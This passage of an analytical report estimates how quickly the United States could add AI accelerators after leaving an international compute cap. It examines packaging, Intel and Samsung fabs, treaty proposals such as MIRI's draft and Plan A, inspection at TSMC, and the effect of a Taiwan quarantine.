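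Interposers may be harder to replace. A silicon interposer is made from a processed wafer, and packaging companies usually buy theirs from a foundry. TSMC makes its own in Taiwan. The CoWoS-L variant used for Blackwell also needs small silicon bridges. Unless TSMC or another foundry makes these parts outside Taiwan, the Peoria plant could be unable to finish a B200 even with American dies and Korean memory.

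Packaging also uses resins and solder materials, many of them from Japan. Testing is easier to move. Amkor's campus will test wafers before assembly and finished packages afterwards, so chips should not have to return to Asia for either step. Some of the testing machines will still be Japanese.

### Ways to finish chips sooner

More money would probably bring Amkor's opening forward by only a few months. Packaging tools take seven to nine months to arrive, so tools ordered in December 2026 would reach Arizona between July and September 2027, about when Amkor expects to finish the building. The company could then install them immediately instead of waiting until early 2028. It would still have to raise its yield and get its customers' approval.

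TSMC could also move tools from Taiwan, but Amkor will have no finished cleanroom in Peoria to put them in until mid-2027. Moving a working line would also reduce total output for months, so redirecting new tools before delivery would make more sense. TSMC is still expanding packaging in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, and Qin and Yang report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that another factory is on the way there. Sending some of that factory's machines to Arizona would reduce Taiwan's future capacity without stopping any current production. TSMC would have to agree, and Taiwan's government might object.

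Packaging chips in South Korea offers the best chance of avoiding Taiwan before 2028. Amkor already does "2.5D" packaging there, which places dies side by side on an interposer, as in CoWoS. Amkor expected its 2.5D revenue to roughly triple in 2026 and was spending most of its equipment budget in Korea. Engel called the country a "short midterm bridge to the U.S." Nvidia could fly wafers from Phoenix to Korea instead of Taiwan, and most of the memory would already be there.

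Nvidia would first have to approve Amkor's process for each chip, and might have to change the package design if TSMC did not share its own method. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and that he believed no other company could, according to 张. He had a reason to play down competitors, and the B200 and Rubin packages are both smaller than that. A Korean route would therefore be most useful for these two chips. Later accelerators with larger packages would be harder to move away from TSMC.

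## Intel's and Samsung's fabs in the United States

Intel makes chips in Arizona on 18A, a process that competes with TSMC's N2, and Samsung is preparing to make 2-nanometre chips in Taylor, Texas. But neither company's American fabs supply accelerators in volume to designers such as Nvidia and Google. Intel uses nearly all of its advanced output in its own processors, and Taylor's first big customer, Tesla, wants chips mainly for cars and robots. A designer that began moving an accelerator to Intel in December 2026 would probably wait until late 2028 for large numbers of chips. Intel could package accelerators sooner, perhaps in 2027, but mostly with dies made by TSMC.

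### 18A output and yield

Intel opened a fab in Chandler, near Phoenix, in the third quarter of 2025 specifically to make 18A wafers, according to Manufacturing Dive. By July 2026, Intel was reportedly making up to 15,000 of them a month "at both sites" (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). The sites are presumably Chandler and Intel's development fabs in Oregon, but 15,000 could be the total or the figure for each. TSMC planned 20,000 wafers a month for its first Arizona fab, so Intel's reported maximum for 18A was either three-quarters of that or one and a half times as much.

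Reports disagree about Intel's yield. In July, TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) relayed a claim that it had risen from 65 per cent to as much as 85 per cent. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November that it was "now at 70%", but did not specify how Intel measured it. The two figures may describe different chips, or the July report may have been too optimistic. Tan had no reason to understate the yield, so 70 per cent seems the safer figure.

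Either figure would be much lower for an accelerator, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a simple approximation is

yield ≈ e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the die in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose Tan's 70 per cent refers to a laptop die of 100 square millimetres. *D* is then about 0.36, and an 800-square-millimetre die, the size of those in a B200, would have a yield of only 6 per cent. If the smaller die's yield were 85 per cent, the larger one's would be 27 per cent. Epoch AI's likeliest figure for TSMC dies of this size is 60 per cent.

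At those yields, 15,000 wafers a month would make about 25,000 to 120,000 accelerators with two dies each, compared with 270,000 from the same number of TSMC's Blackwell wafers. Actual output would probably be higher, because designers can switch off the faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest. They could also build an accelerator from more, smaller dies, but that would mean designing a different chip.

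### Intel's own chips and its outside customers

Intel's foundry business reported revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This includes sales to other parts of Intel (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of internal sales from its company-wide total (Blackwood, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, 2026). If nearly all of those were foundry sales, outside customers paid about $400 million, or 6 per cent of the foundry's revenue. The business lost $1.9 billion in the quarter even though Intel had cut the cost of 18A by 40 per cent (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026).

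On 18 November Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A but did not name it. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. In risk production, a chipmaker makes small batches to prove that a process works. Intel has not disclosed the size of the order or when production will start.

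The word "first" may not be accurate, because Stan points out that Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had already said in August that it would use 18A-P. Microsoft announced in early 2024 that it would make a chip on 18A, and Amazon announced plans for a networking chip later that year. Outside customers have been announcing 18A chips for more than two years, but Intel's fabs still mostly make Intel's own chips. Reports link Apple to 18A-P for future Mac processors, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal.

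Intel would have trouble finding capacity for a big AI customer. According to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), it cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Tan's "immediate priority" in October was to make more Xeon server processors, according to *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026). Intel's data centre revenue had risen by 78 per cent in a year.

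In a breakout, the US government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritise AI chips at Intel's American fabs. Diverting wafers from Xeon server processors would partly defeat the purpose, because AI data centres need those too. It would be better to divert wafers from laptop and desktop chips, and Intel expects PC demand to stay weak until at least mid-2027. But TrendForce relayed reports that Intel was moving 80 to 90 per cent of production of the main processor dies for Nova Lake, its next PC chip, from TSMC to Intel's 18A process, which would use some of Intel's capacity.

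Nova Lake's move to Intel's fabs could still lead to more accelerators in peacetime, because it would free N2 capacity at TSMC. According to TrendForce, AMD, which sells both server processors and accelerators, is likely to benefit. This would not help if fabs in Taiwan had stopped, because the freed capacity is there.

### 14A and the Ohio site

Outside designers seem most interested in Intel's next process, 14A. Eight of the largest, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, were reportedly evaluating it in September, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026). Evaluating a process costs little compared with ordering from it. Intel said in its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected early design commitments from the second half of 2026 into the first half of 2027. Blackwood found no new high-volume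 outside customer for 14A in the October results.

On its next call, in July, Intel (2026) said it would begin risk production of its own 14A products in the second half of 2027. It also committed to high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Earlier that month, the research firm BlueFin had expected this in 2029, according to TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026). Intel knows its own plans better than BlueFin does, but it has a long record of missing its targets. Intel's own products will go first, so large numbers of 14A chips for outside customers seem unlikely before 2029.

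The first 14A wafers will probably come from Intel's existing sites. Intel is building a campus near Columbus, Ohio, that could eventually cost $100 billion, but in February 2025 it postponed the first fab's completion to 2030 and the start of production to 2030 or 2031. Strong demand might bring those dates forward, but in October 2025 Tan said that Intel would add capacity only for outside customers that had committed to using it. Designers may hesitate to commit before they see the capacity. Intel has since raised $23 billion by selling shares, which should let it take more risk.

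### The government's and Nvidia's stakes

The US government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10 per cent of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion it had already promised the company, mostly in subsidies. TechSpot describes the stake, together with Nvidia's investment, as a way to keep at least one American maker of leading-edge logic chips in business in case the country loses access to Taiwan. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In an emergency, the Defense Production Act would give it more control over Intel's production than its shares would.

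A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Under the deal, Intel will design server processors to work with Nvidia's accelerators and PC chips that include Nvidia graphics. The money helps keep Intel's foundry business going, but Nvidia did not commit to making its accelerators there, so the deal does not give the United States a second source of Blackwells or Rubins.

### Moving an accelerator from TSMC to Intel

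Just as TSMC cannot print Rubin on an N4 line, Intel cannot make it on 18A without a redesign.

The work starts with the design rules, which set thousands of limits, such as how narrow each wire can be and how close together features can sit. A foundry supplies them in a process design kit, along with models of how its transistors behave. Designers need a fairly finished kit before they can complete a chip. Intel's kit for 14A took about three months to go from version 0.5 in July 2026 to 0.9 in October. The kit for 18A-P should be further along. But 18A supplies power to transistors from the back of the chip, while N3 does so from the front, so engineers would have to replace all of Rubin's power wiring.

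They would also need new libraries of ready-made logic gates and small blocks of memory, which design software assembles into a chip's circuits. Larger ready-made blocks handle tasks such as exchanging data with HBM. Many of these depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the process, so somebody has to redraw them for Intel's process and test them in silicon. Intel said in July that it was still building and validating its collection for 14A.

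With the libraries ready, software places billions of transistors again and engineers check that signals arrive on time. The finished design then goes to the fab, a step called tape-out. Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving cars, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that TSMC would make the chip (TrendForce, *TSMC’s Arizona Fab Reportedly Meets Only 7% of U.S. Chip Demand*, 2025). Tesla later added Samsung as a second manufacturer, and Musk said the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries turn designs into physical chips differently. Samsung's version had reached tape-out by July 2026 (Nam, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, 2026). This suggests that the work took about a year or less, but Tesla was still developing the chip and already knew Samsung. A year therefore seems a reasonable minimum for moving a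 large accelerator to a foundry that its designer has never used.

After tape-out, the fab makes the first test chips. TSMC takes at least 16 weeks to turn a new wafer into finished accelerators, and Intel is unlikely to be faster with a new customer. If the tests reveal a serious fault, engineers have to correct the design, order new masks and wait months for another batch. Better design software, including AI, could shorten the redesign but not the time needed to make the new wafers.

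The final stage is raising production and yield. Intel's 14A schedule implies roughly 6 to 12 months between risk production and high-volume production. Yield can keep improving for longer. The 70 per cent yield Tan cited came more than a year after the Chandler fab opened, and Intel had been running test wafers long before that.

Redesign would take a year, test chips four months, and reaching volume production another 6 to 12 months, for a total of 22 to 28 months. A project that started in December 2026 would reach volume production between October 2028 and April 2029 if the first test chips worked. The unnamed 18A-P customer may be faster, since it could have begun designing its chip long before it signed.

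Designing a new 2-nanometre chip costs about $725 million, by one widely quoted estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies. Moving an existing design should cost less, because the designer can keep the architecture and most of the software. Nvidia could easily pay even the full amount. The bigger problem would be engineers' time, because the people moving Rubin to Intel could not work on its successor.

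Intel's own AI chips offer at best a partial way around the redesign. TSMC makes Gaudi 3, the accelerator that Intel launched in 2024. Intel is now preparing the GPU D-Series, formerly Crescent Island, which it announced with ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM. That should make it easier to produce in a shortage, but it is meant for running models and would be a poor substitute for a Rubin in training.

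### How EMIB differs from CoWoS

EMIB, Intel's packaging method, sets small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two neighbouring dies need to exchange a lot of data. Ordinary wiring carries everything else. The dies sit directly on the substrate, without the interposer that CoWoS uses. CoWoS-L also has bridges, but they are inside the interposer.

Leaving out the interposer should make EMIB cheaper than CoWoS if its yield is as stable, according to TrendForce. It also means that packages don't have to fit onto a round wafer. Intel planned for packages using EMIB-T, a newer version with vertical connections through the bridges, to exceed eight times the reticle limit in 2026 and 12 times by 2028. TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in volume production are 5.5 times the limit, and TSMC aims for more than 14 times by 2029.

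EMIB still needs HBM and large substrates, both mostly from Asia, and it makes the substrates more complicated.

Microsoft is the first company to say publicly that it will use EMIB in chips it designs. Rojas notes that the companies did not name the chip, the price or a production date when they announced the deal in November. Microsoft designs both an accelerator, Maia, and a server processor, Cobalt, so the deal may not involve an accelerator. 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, reports that the deal is separate from the 18A-P order. The trade press has also linked Google's TPUs to EMIB, but Google has not announced an order. Tan said in July that Intel was preparing EMIB-T for customers who would increase production in 2027, so at least some of this interest seems serious.

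EMIB-T's yield had reportedly improved a great deal by August, but TrendForce still considered the technology's performance and reliability at scale unproven. At a 90 per cent yield, Intel would waste one in ten sets of dies and memory, compared with fewer than one in fifty at the yields TSMC reports for CoWoS.

Only part of Intel's advanced packaging is in the United States. Intel opened a $3.5 billion packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024 and has been building another large one in Penang, Malaysia. The Defense Production Act applies to Rio Rancho but not to Penang, where Washington would need the Malaysian government's cooperation. In a breakout, Intel's installed capacity in New Mexico therefore matters more than its worldwide total.

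### Whether packaging would help sooner than wafers

Intel's packaging should be available to AI companies at least a year before its wafers. Customers plan to increase production with EMIB-T packaging in 2027, while a new accelerator on Intel's 18A-P process is unlikely to reach volume before late 2028. Packaging also requires less redesign, because the transistors can stay as they are and TSMC could keep making the dies on the same process.

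Intel's packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, could be especially useful for chips made in Phoenix. TSMC's second Arizona fab should begin volume production of N3 wafers in the third quarter of 2027, before Amkor opens its packaging plant in Peoria. Trucks could carry those wafers to Rio Rancho in a day. If Intel's packages worked and the memory and substrates arrived, the United States could finish some accelerators without Taiwan by the end of 2027.

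The advantage is much smaller for Blackwell and Rubin, which Nvidia designed for CoWoS. Their electrical contacts match TSMC's interposer, so Nvidia would have to design a new package and perhaps change the contacts and upper wiring of the dies. It would then have to test the result under heat and heavy use. If the redesign and testing took a year from December 2026, and packaging and final tests took about two more months, the first chips would arrive in early 2028, around the time Amkor plans to start. A chip already designed for EMIB would avoid most of this delay.

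Memory and N3 wafers are also short in late 2026, so a new EMIB line might mostly use dies and memory that would otherwise go to CoWoS lines in Taiwan. That would move packaging work to the United States, which has some value in a crisis, but it would not increase the number of accelerators.

Packaging is therefore the faster way for Intel to help, but it leaves the United States dependent on TSMC for dies. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, Rio Rancho could package only dies from Arizona's wafers and those already in storage.

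### Samsung's fab in Texas

Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two factories in Taylor, near Austin, according to TechSpot. The first will use Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for AI6, its next chip after AI5, and Samsung plans to make its version of AI5 in Taylor too.

*Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September that Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, had already begun production. But two months later, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that trial operations were expected in December and mass production in 2027. The September report may refer to a few early wafers. Either way, the fab is unlikely to supply many chips before 2027.

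Samsung still has to prove that it can make 2-nanometre chips in Taylor with a competitive yield. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Tesla's deliveries and possible orders from Broadcom both depend on this. An order from Broadcom could matter more for a breakout, because Broadcom helps Google make TPUs. If Samsung matched the yield of TSMC's Blackwell lines, every 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 180,000 accelerators with two large dies each. A new process in a new fab will probably have a much lower yield at first, and Tesla has the first claim on the wafers. Another designer would also have to redesign its chips, as it would at Intel, so one that started in December 2026 would be unlikely to get large numbers of chips from Taylor before late 2028.

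Unlike TSMC and Intel, Samsung makes HBM as well as logic and advanced packages, so it could in principle supply a complete accelerator without any work in Taiwan. But its HBM fabs and main packaging lines are in South Korea. Dies from Taylor would still have to go there for packaging, and the US government would need Seoul's cooperation to get them back.

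## How fast the United States could add accelerators after leaving a compute cap

If the United States left a compute cap at the end of 2026, American companies would start with about 22 million accelerators. In the first year, they would receive roughly 15 to 24 million more if Taiwan kept supplying them, and fewer than a million if it refused. These figures are rough, and the agreement could change them greatly, because some proposals would let chip production grow and others would hold it down.

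### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

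Countries would keep their existing accelerators. Within 120 days, owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a declared data centre open to inspectors. They could continue running existing AI models there.

The draft is stricter about new chips. Inspectors would track each accelerator from the production of its memory and logic dies to its installation, and a plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also limit annual production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. This limit is meant to stop a member from building up enough production capacity for a quick breakout.

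The rule on chipmaking equipment would constrain the United States more. Selling lithography or packaging machines for AI chips, even to another member, would require the consent of the whole council. China could therefore block sales of the machines for new American fabs, which would keep most production in Taiwan.

Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty that China leads, so Scher and colleagues model their solution on nuclear diplomacy. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Their draft treaty would encourage Taiwan to make a similar declaration about AI and open its plants to inspection. If the United States then broke out, Taiwan would have to choose between keeping its pledge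 and supporting the country it most relies on for protection.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 to recommend how governments should handle superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research but let computing power keep growing. According to Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

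That means roughly fivefold growth a year until 2033. TSMC's packaging capacity has slightly more than doubled each year, so the rest would have to come from better chips or much faster factory construction. The scenario does include AI and robots speeding up industry.

Inspectors under Plan A would also check that TSMC, Intel and the Chinese foundry SMIC sent new chips only to licensed sites, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander expects this to be easy because the factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That seems too confident about Taiwan, whose government already limits which processes TSMC may take abroad. Friedman also points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection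 has not started or is not on track.

Letting computing power grow makes a breakout more dangerous. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Under Plan A, each side could therefore destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. Chips would stop working without regular codes from the rival country, and the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia while China built its own in Canada.

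Each country would also store chips matching its computing power before the deal. Forethought gives the split as 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of active computing power and China has 20 per cent. Mutual destruction would therefore raise the American advantage over China from less than twofold to tenfold.

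Davidson argues that both sides would have to destroy fabs as well, or the country that broke out would quickly rebuild. Plan A therefore puts American and Chinese fabs where the other country can easily destroy them. The essay does not cover what would happen to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which an American rebuilding effort would depend on.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| American stock | stays, under inspection | grows, but China can destroy the newer part |
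| Flow of new chips | tracked, perhaps held to replacement and modest growth | tracked, growing very fast |
| Taiwan's role | acts as if bound and admits inspectors | supplies only licensed sites |

Davidson would rather start by banning growth in computing power and the building of fabs, while letting AI software improve slowly. An AI Futures researcher writes in *additional research for plan a* that a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power would be more enforceable than the published one. That version would be closer to MIRI's draft and would leave the United States with a smaller flow of new accelerators when it left the cap.

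### What inspectors at TSMC would see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that six call for tracking chip production, three for inspecting fabs and only two for capping output. They consider production easy to control because few companies are involved, and they think nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips.

Inspectors in Taiwan would get no warning of a breakout that used chips already in American data centres. They would get more warning of steps that took longer to produce accelerators:

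| American step | Earliest extra accelerators | Visible sign at TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Put installed chips to new use | none needed | none |
| Redirect finished chips | within weeks | shipments to unlicensed buyers |
| Switch wafers from phones to AI | 4 months | different masks and wafer starts |
| Order new packaging lines | about 12 months | tool orders, then installation |
| Build a new N3 fab | 18 months at best | construction |

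Signs of a breakout would be easier to recognize under a production cap. If the quota allowed only replacement chips, a large rise in AI wafer production would be a violation, and inspectors could spot it months before the accelerators shipped. Under Plan A, production would be rising anyway, so another Nvidia order would look normal until the chips went to a prohibited destination.

The United States could also accumulate chips legally and leave the agreement later. Inspectors would need to be in American data centres to catch a breakout in its first weeks.

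### Three breakouts in numbers

The next table shows the estimated cumulative number of accelerators, in millions, that American companies would receive after a breakout at the end of December 2026.

| Case | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan supplies | 4–6 | 15–24 | 34–57 | 56–100 |
| Taiwan refuses | 0–0.5 | 0–0.9 | 0–2.7 | 1.2–8.7 |
| Production restarts after years of halt | 0 | 0–2.7 | 1–22 | 9–43 |

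The estimates count every accelerator equally, although newer ones do more work, and they ignore failures and retirements.

The estimate of the starting stock begins with the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, using Epoch AI's data. They attribute 1.12 million of these to China. Five more months at the mid-2026 rate of 1.6 million a month would bring the total to about 28 million by December. If the United States has 80 per cent, as in Plan A before the deal, it has about 22 million. That percentage is a share of computing power in a scenario, so it only approximates the American share of chips today.

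### A breakout with Taiwan supplying

This case assumes that the cap had let production run normally until the breakout and that Taiwan kept filling American orders.

**The United States could repurpose its installed chips from the first day.** Many of them serve customers, so the government would have to shut down or shrink some commercial services. The agreement might also have made the chips harder to use for training. MIRI's draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than running a finished model. Engineers would then have to replace network equipment before starting a large training run.

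A rival's kill switch would be a bigger obstacle. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, either country would eventually be able to shut down Plan A's chips at any time, though they might have to use cruder methods at first. The calculation assumes that the United States can disable any such controls.

**In months 1 to 4, new deliveries would be accelerators already in production.** In the low case, world output stays at the mid-2026 rate of 1.6 million a month, and American companies take 80 per cent. In the high case, output is 2 million a month, roughly what TSMC's expected year-end packaging capacity could support. Washington stops most exports in this case, and American companies take 90 per cent.

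The high case also includes half a million finished accelerators from company inventories. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026. If three-quarters of that were AI chips, it would equal about a million B200s at their production cost. But finished goods also include boards and other equipment, so half a million seems safer.

**In months 5 to 12, wafers switched from other products could start to raise accelerator output.** Diverting every remaining N3 wafer would add only 16 per cent to AI's supply in 2027. In the high case, diverted wafers and expansion that TSMC had already planned raise world output to 2.3 million a month. In the low case, it stays at 1.6 million because memory remains scarce.

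**In months 13 to 24, packaging lines ordered after the breakout would start producing.** World output would average 1.9 million accelerators a month in the low case and 3 million in the high case. Making 3 million a month would require about 250,000 packaging wafers a month, at 12 Rubins per wafer. Some in the market already expect capacity in that range by the end of 2027.

**In months 25 to 36, new fabs would matter more.** Output averages 2.3 million a month in the low case and 4 million in the high case. Most of the extra logic wafers would come from fabs that TSMC had started building before the breakout, such as the second new N3 fab in Tainan. A fab built from bare ground after the breakout would probably add little within three years.

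Most of these accelerators would have existed without a breakout. By leaving the agreement, the United States would escape limits on how it used them and could keep more of them. But even in the high case, it could speed up production only modestly in the first year.

The estimates are well below the recent trend. If the world's stock of accelerators kept doubling every nine months, it would grow by about 43 million in the first year. At 12 to 15 accelerators per wafer, TSMC's planned packaging lines could not finish that many. The number produced would be higher if accelerators were smaller or if AI made factory construction much faster.

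Electricity could be a tighter limit than chips. A B200 uses about 1.8 kilowatts in its rack, so 15 million would need roughly 28 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Some of the chips the table counts as delivered would sit in storage until data centres had power for them.

### If Taiwan refused

Taiwan might refuse because it had promised to follow the agreement, or because China had threatened it. This case assumes a complete refusal, in which Taiwan exports no accelerators, packages no American wafers and keeps the chips it has in production. That would hurt Taiwan too, since many of TSMC's biggest customers are American. A partial refusal, with ordinary deliveries but no priority for the United States, would be closer to the low case with Taiwan supplying.

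The United States could still order TSMC's first Arizona fab to make enough Blackwell dies for up to 360,000 B200s a month, but it would have almost nowhere to package them in 2027. The low case assumes that South Korean and American packaging companies cannot get suitable interposers without TSMC. Under that assumption, the first accelerators finished in the United States arrive in early 2029, at 100,000 a month.

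In the high case, American companies begin with half a million finished accelerators from inventories outside Taiwan. Amkor's Korean plants then package 100,000 a month from month 9, once Nvidia approves the process. Total output rises to 200,000 a month from month 19, after Amkor's Arizona plant opens, and averages 500,000 a month in the third year, when Phoenix supplies N3 wafers and Intel does some of the packaging.

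This assumes that the Arizona fabs get chemicals, spare parts and enough engineers despite the dispute. Even then, the United States would receive only about 9 per cent as many accelerators over three years as in the high case with Taiwanese supply.

The US stock of AI chips could shrink in the meantime. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. If the average were five years, American companies would retire about 4.5 million chips a year, more than they could replace before the third year even in the high case. They would have good reason to run old chips for longer, as Meta is already doing in some of its data centres.

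### Restarting halted production

Governments could halt AI chip production while letting fabs make other chips. Scher and colleagues consider this an alternative if tracking fails, with inspectors checking that the plants do not secretly make accelerators. The N3 machines could continue making phone processors, so the staff who run them would stay in practice, but CoWoS and HBM lines would have little to make without accelerators.

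Nobody seems to have stopped an advanced chip industry for years and then restarted it, so any estimate has to rely on comparisons with new plants. The high case assumes that Taiwan cooperates and that making phone chips has kept the logic lines running. It allows about four months to make and package new dies, plus two months to restart the packaging and memory plants. Accelerator deliveries begin after month 6 and rise steadily over the next 12 months to 2 million a month worldwide, of which American companies take 90 per cent.

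The low case assumes that all the production lines have shut down but still have their machines. Restarting them takes 18 months, based on the 16 months that TSMC's AP8 plant seems to have needed plus two to package and ship the first chips. Output then takes two years to reach 1.6 million a month, which matches the slow end of Wei's rule for new fabs, and American companies take 80 per cent of it.

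Restarting old machines might be faster than starting new ones, which engineers would first have to install. But experienced staff would have left, and suppliers of special films and gases might have closed their production lines. A shortage of any one of these materials could delay the whole restart.

Dismantling the plants would cause a much longer delay. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if governments had decommissioned both existing chips and the supply chain. They do not calculate this figure, but it is plausible. Under Wei's rule, a single fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full output, and ASML and the memory makers might have to rebuild their own factories first. They nevertheless chose to keep existing chips and plants so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspections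 and enforcement to deal with the shorter breakout time.

### When installed chips are enough

The United States might not need new chips from Taiwan for a short breakout, because it already has 22 million accelerators installed. In three months, those could provide about 67 million chip-months of work, where a chip-month is one accelerator running for a month. Even if Taiwan kept supplying chips, new deliveries would add only 6 to 10 million chip-months, because many would arrive near the end of the three months. If Taiwan stopped all deliveries on the first day, the United States would lose 8 to 13 per cent of the combined total.

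One large training run would need only a tiny part of the stock. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s could perform a hundred times as many operations in about 12 days. Those 100,000 chips would be less than half a per cent of the number American companies have.

This objection to worrying about Taiwan is strong under any cap that, like MIRI's draft, restricts how countries use their chips but lets them keep a large stock. Better algorithms would strengthen it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Their treaty would ban the relevant research, but some might continue in secret.

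The objection is weaker if the breakout takes years. At the delivery rates in the table, new accelerators would have done more total work than the original stock after 21 to 32 months. Newer chips are faster, so they would actually reach that point sooner. A cap designed to keep countries two or three years from a dangerous system would therefore leave time for Taiwan's production to matter.

It also fails if the agreement has removed most of the installed chips, or halted production long enough for them to wear out. The United States would then have to wait for new chips, and its breakout time would depend largely on the restart times.

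Under Plan A, how fast the United States could add accelerators depends on whether China destroys America's newer data centres. If it does not, the United States could use the huge stock of accelerators it has built since the deal. Forethought reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster, which implies that it would be 25 times faster by 2033. A process that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks, too short for new chips from Taiwan to make a difference.

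If China destroyed the data centres, the United States would have to rely on its stored chips and would need new ones to rebuild. Davidson doubts that China would do this, since the United States would respond by destroying China's data centres. Both countries would suffer enormous economic losses, and the United States might already have copied its best AI models elsewhere.

### How growth during the agreement shortens the warning

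In Gan's model, the time a follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over a two-year pause, as computing power doubles every six months. The leader and follower are generic countries and the inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts for China or the United States.

The model is sensitive to the flow of chips. If computing power doubled every three months, the inspections needed to deter cheating would become too expensive at month 10.9, compared with month 18.9 in the main example.

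An American breakout would be a breakout by the leader. One version of the model replaces the leader's fixed 12-month window with one that shrinks as computing power grows. If a breakout becomes decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in the first 12 months without a pause, the time it needs is

months needed = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12))

where *d* is the number of months the pause has already lasted. The result is 12 months at the start, 7.02 after one year and 3.86 after two. The formula contains 12-month doublings because a year's fourfold growth in computing power only doubles the speed of research in the model.

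The model does not include Taiwan, but its equations allow a rough inference about what a cut-off would achieve, assuming that all growth in American computing power depends on Taiwan. If deliveries stopped on the first day of the pause, research capacity would never grow, and a breakout at any later date would take 12/ln 2, or 17.3, months.

If deliveries instead continued for two years and stopped on the day of the breakout, research capacity would already have quadrupled, so the breakout would take 4.3 months, compared with 3.9 if Taiwan kept supplying chips. That cutoff would give the other countries less than two extra weeks, while limiting production from the start would give them more than a year.

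## What a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop

Taiwan might be unable to keep supplying the United States even if it wanted to. China claims the island as its territory and could cut it off with a customs quarantine, a military blockade or an invasion. Under a mild quarantine, accelerators might keep leaving Taiwan for months. If cargo flights stopped, American companies would receive only about one to three weeks' worth of new accelerators. They normally receive about 300,000 a week, 80 per cent of world deliveries in mid-2026.

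### A customs quarantine

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has studied a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion of Taiwan. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement, while a blockade is mainly military. CSIS considers a quarantine more likely in the near term. In one CSIS scenario, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that will take effect in 48 hours. Every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan must then file a customs declaration with China. The Chinese coast guard may board ships and question crews, and China threatens to fine companies that ignore the rules.

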